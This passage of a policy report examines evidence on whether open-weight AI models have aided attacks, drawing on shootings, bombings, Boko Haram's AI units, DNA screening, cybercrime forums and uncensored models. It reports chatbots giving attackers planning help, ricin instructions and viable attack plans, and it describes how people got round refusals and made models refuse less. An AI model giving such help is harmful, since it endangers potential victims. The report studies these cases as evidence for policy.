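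| February 2026 | An 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | ChatGPT | OpenAI, and a victim's family in a lawsuit |
| August 2026 | Police in Montreal arrested a teenager before any attack | none | Police |

Three of the five cases involved ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's closed models, so as far as anyone knows they didn't involve open weights. In the Palm Springs case, the authorities had records from a chat application that they didn't name. The FBI says the bomber looked up information on his phone. Phones can run only small models, which suggests he used a hosted service that runs the model on a company's computers. But companies host open-weight models too, so he may have used either an open or a closed model.

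It is harder to tell whether AI changed the outcome. Florida's attorney general, who announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI a year after the shooting, says that ChatGPT told the suspect when and where on campus he would find the most people. The suspect was a student there and could presumably have worked that out himself. So far the attorney general's claim is an allegation. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" and that the company gave police the account it believed to be his.

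The Palm Springs bomber asked a chatbot about explosives, which is closer to the kind of help people worry about. The chatbot may have helped him improve the bomb, but he also needed large amounts of chemicals, which it couldn't supply. Police later arrested a man they suspect of helping to supply them. Nobody has published a comparison of what the bomber already knew with what he learned from the chatbot, so it could have helped him a lot or not at all.

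Tumbler Ridge was the deadliest of these attacks, but there is less evidence that a chatbot helped than in the other cases. In June 2025, eight months before the killings, OpenAI banned an account linked to the killer because of activity related to violence. It didn't tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The ban doesn't show that ChatGPT helped to plan the killings.

None of these attacks killed ten people, and none involved a biological or chemical weapon.

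### A poisoning charge that prosecutors dropped

In October 2025, police in Charlotte, North Carolina, charged a woman with attempted murder, accusing her of putting prescription drugs in her husband's energy drink. According to The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*, an officer's affidavit said she had used ChatGPT to look into lethal drug combinations and the effects of several plant poisons, including ricin. Police didn't accuse her of making or using ricin.

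Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. In November the husband sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife work out a detailed plan to kill him. His complaint includes what he says are screenshots of her conversations. If genuine, they may show what ChatGPT told her, but not that she poisoned anyone.

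This case involves one alleged victim, a closed model and no finding of guilt. It also shows how easily a count of precursors can change. Someone keeping a list of AI-assisted ricin cases might have added this one in October 2025 and removed it six months later. A stricter compiler would never have added it, because asking about ricin is not the same as trying to get it. Righetti found only about eight public ricin cases in the United States this century, so including or excluding a single case matters a good deal.

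Experts have got more alarming answers from chatbots than anything in this case. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) discusses a *New York Times* report in which biosecurity specialists got detailed suggestions about acquiring and spreading pathogens from publicly available chatbots. The specialists were testing the chatbots rather than plotting an attack, and they could recognise a good answer, which many of the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial probably couldn't.

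### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed study of an armed group's use of AI is *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, which the terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich published at Cambridge University on 10 July 2026. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 (*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich, 2026).

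The former members said that both factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The factions asked the chatbots to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong afterwards. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed questions up to their commanders or to special AI units, which consulted a chatbot and sent back an answer. These units had five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

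Foreign jihadists, some linked to the Islamic State, brought laptops and trained selected commanders. One session had 30 to 50 participants. The trainers also helped with paid subscriptions and taught people how to get around refusals.

The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* retells an episode in which soldiers dug a trench around a military base, stopping attackers on motorcycles. The attackers asked AI how to jump the trench, then modified their motorcycles and practised. Some riders died practising before the group mounted a successful attack.

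Three of the six tools are connected to open weights. DeepSeek publishes its models, Meta AI ran at the time on Meta's open-weight Llama models, and xAI has released the weights of older versions of Grok. But the former members described subscriptions, refusals and switching accounts when a company blocked one, which are features of hosted services. The group would not have needed spare accounts to run a model on its own laptops, which could probably have handled only small models. It also had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are all closed, so it could probably have got much the same help without the other three.

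Even so, this is the closest thing to an exception to the absence of mass-casualty attacks after open-weight releases. A raid that kills ten people meets the threshold for a mass-casualty attack whatever weapons the attackers use. Boko Haram's insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people in 17 years, or roughly 2,000 a year, according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, so many of its attacks must have met that threshold. If the former members are right, chatbots have probably already helped with some of those attacks.

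Nobody has established a link between any of those attacks and an open-weight model. The commander who described the trench attack said only that "we used AI". An overall effect would also be hard to see in the death toll. If AI had made the insurgency 10 percent deadlier, there would be about 200 more deaths a year, an increase that could easily go unnoticed amid the war's normal fluctuations.

### How far to believe the former members

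Premium Times' journalists reviewed the 93-page study and found that many of its central claims can't be independently verified. The study contains no company records or forensic evidence from devices. Juelich acknowledges this and says she can't determine whether AI made the group more capable, only that former members thought it had.

People who have left an armed group may exaggerate how sophisticated it was. Some of the 27 may have been repeating what commanders told them, because most fighters never used the tools. But people from both factions gave similar accounts, although the factions are rivals and got their training through different contacts. Juelich has also worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, so she should be harder to fool than a visiting reporter. The 27 are unlikely to have invented the AI units altogether.

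Claims about results deserve more doubt. One former member said that bombs became more powerful after AI suggested changes, and another said that the group learned to send 20 fighters where it had once sent 200. Both claims may be true, but Juelich notes that jihadist networks have long shared weapons skills and battlefield tactics through the same channels they now use to share knowledge of AI. A fighter who saw better bombs after foreign trainers arrived couldn't easily tell how much of the improvement came from the trainers and how much from the chatbot.

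The study offers little evidence on biological and chemical weapons. Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, and The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the group had considered them before. Neither faction has acquired CBRN weapons, according to ADF Magazine. The group had some interest in such weapons, staff assigned to AI and help from abroad, but it used the chatbots to get better at what it already did.

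That fits Olvera's argument that AI makes both bombs and viruses easier to make, so it needn't change which one an attacker chooses. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, takes a similar view in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, where he calls AI a "force multiplier" that is less likely to produce new types of attack. This offers only limited reassurance about biological attacks, because the chatbots of that period may not have been good enough to make an exotic weapon attractive.

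### About three years before the public heard

Boko Haram's attacks made the news when they happened, but its use of chatbots stayed largely out of public view for about three years. Former members say that it began in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Depending on the month, between two and a half and three and a half years passed before Juelich published her study. The first one and a half to two and a half of those years were over before she began the interviews, and publication took about another year. (Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, but Juelich's own dates are the better evidence.)

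During that time, most experts believed that jihadists were adopting AI slowly and using it mainly for propaganda. The experts had relied largely on posts in internet forums and on the messaging service Telegram, where one would expect to find propaganda. The other uses were going on in camps in north-east Nigeria and would probably have left little evidence online.

If a group had started using DeepSeek-R1 as soon as it came out in January 2025, and the news took equally long to emerge, the public would hear about it between mid-2027 and mid-2028. With the same delay, use of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, would become public between December 2028 and December 2029. ADF Magazine reports that Juelich's interviewees were last involved with the two factions in 2024, although HSToday dates some of the training sessions they described to 2025. Either way, they could have seen little or nothing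 of what the group did with R1, and nothing of what it has done with 2026 models.

One case is a poor basis for estimating how long a group's use of AI usually stays secret. Boko Haram's delay may be an overestimate, because intelligence agencies or AI companies may have known before the public did. It could also be shorter than is typical, since delays can be measured only in cases that are eventually discovered. If other groups have kept their use of AI secret since 2023, their delays are already as long as Boko Haram's and still growing.

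The use of AI in the American bombings came to light much faster. Officials described the Las Vegas attacker's use of ChatGPT in the same month as the explosion, and the FBI described the Palm Springs bomber's use of AI less than three weeks after his attack. Both attackers were dead, and the country's police were well equipped to investigate them. If either man had run a model on his own computer, investigators might have found the files there too.

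A lone attacker is therefore likely to leave evidence that police can find quickly after an attack. This is somewhat reassuring, because warnings about open-weight models and biology mainly concern novices working alone or in small groups. But it doesn't reveal people who try and give up, since nobody searches their computers. Evidence about organised groups is also scattered. The national security expert Rebecca Hersman points out in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) that companies see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies hold classified reports and researchers conduct interviews, but nobody has a safe way to combine these.

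### Why attackers have had little need for open weights

Somebody planning a shooting or a bombing can often get answers from an ordinary chatbot. In a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to Malay Mail. DW reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online, sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models and judged that 32 percent produced usable information. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks.

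These tests measure how willing chatbots are to answer, not how much the answers help. Google said that CNN had tested an older model, and that the current one gave nothing "actionable" beyond what people could find in a library or on the open web. Google had a motive to say so, but comparing a chatbot's answers with those sources is the right way to judge uplift.

If closed models answer this often, the lack of safeguards in an open-weight model gives an ordinary attacker less of an advantage. That may explain why so many of the named tools are closed. Closed tools may also be named more often because companies can search their records for an attacker's account and hand it to the police, as OpenAI did in Florida. A plotter who runs a model at home is less likely to appear on a list of known plots.

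*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from GovAI, argues that AI could make plotters more skilled by giving them better advice, and could also make them harder to detect, for instance by reducing their need to contact other people for support. The known cases are mostly evidence about the effect on skill, because ICCT's dataset would not include anyone whom AI helped to avoid detection altogether.

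The preference for hosted chatbots may not last. Daniel Byman, a terrorism expert at Georgetown University, told *The New York Times* that groups are already "mixing and matching" AI systems to avoid safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a report he co-wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that terrorists will rely on commercial models and open-source tools, with effects that build up gradually. Juelich says society is "only as strong as the weakest one" of the AI companies. If all of them tightened their safeguards, a group with its own AI unit would have more reason to download a model, which would leave no company account to find.

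## What can purchases, forums and downloads reveal about open-weight models?

Purchases, forums and downloads so far reveal little about whether open-weight models have led more people to attempt attacks. Questions to chatbots, DNA orders, posts on criminal forums and downloads of modified models are all much more common than plots, so a change could show up in them sooner. But AI companies and DNA suppliers publish hardly any totals, and the public data on forums and downloads mostly reflect how popular AI is. The clearest finding is that members of cybercrime forums mostly use closed models and complain that open ones work less well.

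| Signal | Who holds the data | What the public sees | Could it register a change after an open release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to a hosted chatbot | The AI company | Leaks and selected cases | Yes, but the count might fall as people switch to the open model |
| Questions to a model on someone's own computer | Only the user | Nothing | No |
| Orders for synthetic DNA | Each supplier | No regular totals | Perhaps, if someone combined the suppliers' records |
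| Posts on open forums | Anyone who collects them | Academic studies | Yes for talk, less reliably for use |
| Downloads of modified models | The site that distributes them | A count for each model | Yes for supply, but not for intent |

### Hundreds of questions about poisons and pathogens

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. OpenAI banned the accounts but didn't tell the police. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the story to 25 July. Pearl (2026) writes in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that the newspaper's sources included current and former employees of the big AI companies. They said experts had reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers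 "deadly accurate".

OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that OpenAI also said it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and tells the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk.

"Hundreds" is hard to turn into a rate because the sources differ on the period it covers. Pearl places the questions in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says people had been asking them since then. It is also unclear how many people were serious. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that Claude, Gemini and Grok received similar questions, and that people familiar with the exchanges couldn't tell real attempts from tests of what a chatbot would answer.

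At least one conversation sounds like a real precursor. Mediafax describes a user who asked how to make ricin, got detailed instructions and mentioned killing their parents. The public heard about it only because people talked to a newspaper. Public ricin cases are so rare that this one would noticeably raise the American count if the user was American and meant it.

CybersecAsia says that such questions surged after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. If so, people may have been responding to a more capable model, and one would hope to detect a similar response after an open release. But the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 says that OpenAI also built a system that year to identify users who might be trying to develop biological weapons, so some of the surge may reflect better detection.

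Such a system also produces false alarms. Digi24 reports that ChatGPT gets about 2.5 billion requests a day. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless request in a million would flag about 2,500 every day, so the number of flags alone is a poor measure of how many users are dangerous.

### What a company can learn from its own customers

A company that hosts a model can read a whole series of conversations and judge how much the model helped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

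One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept this work on its weakest models, and the company judged that Claude had mostly provided clerical help with planning and data analysis. In another case, a customer used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox in about an hour, and the filters didn't block the work.

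The people in all five cases were working scientists, not novices plotting an attack, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant any harm. It banned accounts partly because users had hidden their locations, and it found the purpose of the research hard to judge even with access to the conversations. In 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

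The cases also show how quickly a company can lose track of a user. One of the five involved a platform that resold access to Claude to dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer also set it up to send a competitor's more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't say whether that model had open weights. If it did, and the platform ran it on its own computers, no AI company would have had a record of those questions.

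Anthropic learned of one locally run model only because the person running it was also using Claude. The user, who was in China and building software for electronic warfare, ran the model on an internal network and connected the software to it.

A release of open weights could therefore reduce the number of dangerous questions that companies see while the total number rises. Suppose 400 people a year ask a hosted chatbot about weapons. A new open model then raises the number of people asking any model to 480, but a quarter of them run the open model on their own computers. The company hosting the chatbot would see 360 people, 10 percent fewer than before, although the total had risen by 20 percent.

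Companies that host open models could keep records too, but the customers with most to hide have the most reason to avoid them.

Published numbers of banned accounts also don't show whether there are more attackers than before. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose them because it had enough detail to study their techniques, and says they are only a subset of the accounts it banned in that period. They are useful for learning what attackers do with Claude. To show whether the number of attackers has grown, a company would have to publish the total number of banned accounts for each period and say when it had changed its detection methods.

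### What a suspicious DNA order means

Someone who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would normally have to buy synthetic DNA, and the supplier can see the order no matter which AI model the customer used.

Suppliers that screen orders compare the requested sequence with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for that person's work. If a sequence matches, an expert reviews it and may ask the customer to explain. The supplier can then refuse the order and alert the authorities. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a shared protocol of this kind, but some suppliers are not members.

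The companies don't regularly publish how many orders they flag or refuse. They have commercial reasons to keep this private, since a list of flagged orders would reveal what their customers are working on. So nobody outside the companies and the authorities can tell whether suspicious orders have become more common since January 2025.

A suspicious order usually has an innocent explanation. People who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need pieces of dangerous pathogens, and harmless organisms share some of the same genes. Suppose a supplier gets 100,000 orders a year, one of them from an attacker, and its screening flags 90 percent of attackers' orders and 1 percent of everyone else's. The screening would flag about 1,000 orders, and the chance that any given one came from the attacker would be less than one in 1,000.

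Checking the customers helps a great deal. If the staff can clear 99 percent of the innocent orders they flagged, and never clear an attacker's by mistake, about ten innocent orders remain. Each remaining order then has about an 8 percent chance of being the attacker's, which would justify a call to the police even though it is probably a false alarm.

In the same example, a supplier might not notice if an open model doubled the number of attackers from one to two. The average number of orders left after the checks would rise from about 11 a year to about 12, but the total would vary by more than that from year to year by chance.

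The kind of customer whose orders are flagged might reveal more than the number of flags. If models were helping novices, suppliers should see more flagged orders from people who have no laboratory or can't explain what they ordered. Combining suppliers' records would also help, because someone who tries several companies looks much more suspicious than someone with one refused order, which may be a misunderstanding. Even if the new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA improve screening, the public won't be able to follow the trend unless somebody publishes totals.

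Orders for chemicals are a weaker signal, since many dangerous ones have ordinary uses such as fumigation.

### What criminals say about open models

Hackers talk about their tools in public much more than would-be poisoners do. The largest study of what hackers say about AI is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "AI", "GPT" and "Claude". They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

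Software sorted these threads into topics, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions. They picked out some of the threads with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers to keep control of the data. About 80 percent of the threads it picked out were about AI coding, but it almost always put them in the wrong category.

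Forum members mostly preferred closed models. They reported that open models running offline were slower, needed a lot of computing power and gave much worse results. The appeal of offline models was that a company couldn't update them. From late 2024, members complained that tricks for getting around the safeguards in ChatGPT and similar models stopped working within days or a week, and they talked more about offline models, where such tricks keep working. Many also said that DeepSeek refused requests less often than American models.

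Even the "dark" chatbots advertised for crime were less special than they looked. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, built on a small open model that anyone could use. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these products had helped beginners learn to hack or build working tools. More experienced forum members saved time with AI, mostly on ordinary programming.

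The researchers later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads. If the new threads all date from the extra seven months, the monthly number rose from about 2,600 to about 11,000, though some may be older threads that the archive had since added. When Hughes and colleagues read a sample, they found mass adoption of Claude, a closed model, for routine coding, as in legitimate companies, so the rise in threads could be misleading if taken alone as a warning sign.

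The forum posts could have shown a change after DeepSeek released R1, but the study wasn't designed to look for one. The researchers tracked how often members mentioned Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and several other products, but not DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi. Their sample also ends six days before Moonshot released Kimi K3 and weeks after GLM-5.2 came out, so complaints about the quality of open models mostly concern older, weaker ones.

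Absence of evidence is more informative here than it is with ricin, because members of these forums have long turned anything useful into guides, tools and paid services, and they already resell chatbot accounts. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had given beginners important new skills, a market for it would have appeared on the forums. The lack of such a market is good evidence against a large effect on low-level hackers up to mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence about governments and closed criminal groups, which don't discuss their methods on forums that anyone can join.

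Anthropic draws nearly the opposite conclusion from its own cases. It says sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers" and describes lone individuals who ran campaigns against many victims. Both accounts could be right, because they describe different people. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. Most of the people in the forum study were trying to make small sums from spam websites, fake profiles and similar schemes. But neither the forums nor Anthropic's cases point to open-weight models as the main source of help.

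### What extremists say

There is less research on extremist forums, and it doesn't cover weapons. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) looks at a politics board on the anonymous site 4chan, where users compare image generators, share guides to adapting them and make propaganda with Nazi symbols. The tools they discuss include DALL-E, which is closed, and StyleGAN, which is openly available. This shows that some extremists are willing and able to modify a model, but making an offensive picture requires much less secrecy than planning an attack.

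A lack of posts about asking a model for help with weapons is also weak evidence that an extremist forum's members aren't doing it. Experts who relied on forum posts seem to have missed Boko Haram's use of chatbots.

### Counting models that refuse less

People who modify an open model to refuse fewer requests often share the result on Hugging Face. Anyone can count these modified models, although the counts differ. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 models on the site. The number of new modified models grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

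The security company 10a Labs searched the site for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run at home. An AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its work against human judgments, so the exact totals are somewhat uncertain.

Modified models are hard to withdraw because people copy them. Three accounts published about half of the compressed copies, but when one of those accounts was no longer on Hugging Face, other people's copies of modified models were still available.

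These counts can show that people are adopting a new open model or tool, but not that more people want to hurt someone. Before November 2025, people published about 89 original modified models a month. Then somebody released a tool that automated most of the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The share of new models based on Chinese ones also rose, from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the spring of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's popular Qwen family.

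A download is even weaker evidence of intent. Lin and colleagues found an average of 15,461 downloads per modified model, or about 179 million in total. The tenth most popular had more than 2.5 million. If 100 would-be attackers each downloaded an average model once, they would add less than 1 percent to its count. One person or automated program can also download the same model many times, and someone who copies it from a friend isn't counted.

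Most people who want such a model probably want it for another reason. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used modified models. Of these, 37 percent were general chatbots and 16 percent were cybersecurity tools, which defenders use as well as attackers. Others were for erotic role play. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious, but that category is broad, and only nine projects were dedicated to generating malicious software.

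The models people modify most are also much smaller than the ones that cause most concern. About 41 percent of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop, whereas Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 have far more. To learn about dangerous use, researchers would need to know who was running modified near-frontier models and what they asked them. Hugging Face can't provide that information because it can't see what people do with a model after they download it.

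### Who has to report what

US law doesn't generally require AI companies to tell the authorities when someone asks a chatbot about biological weapons or poisons. Each company decides whether to ban the account, investigate or call the police. IBTimes UK reports that the companies defend this flexibility by arguing that strict rules could disrupt legitimate research.

If companies had to pass on every flagged question, the police would receive an enormous number, mostly from students, novelists and people testing the filter. But companies could publish totals without naming anybody. American law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and a national clearinghouse publishes yearly totals. Similar totals for weapons questions would at least let researchers see a trend in the use of hosted models, though they would miss anyone who ran a model at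 home.

American police forces don't have to report the plots they stop locally, so researchers rely on press releases and court records, which may not mention AI. If police charge a man with possessing an illegal weapon, prosecutors can prove the charge without finding out which chatbot he used, and they have little reason to examine his computer for a downloaded model. A plot could therefore become public without anyone recording that AI assisted it.

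In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks more systematically, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the evidence crossed them.

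President Biden requested that report in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The government doesn't appear to have set up the full programme since then. CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department, still does some of this work. Its tests measure what a model can do, but they don't gather reports of banned accounts, refused DNA orders or foiled plots, which might show what people are doing with it.
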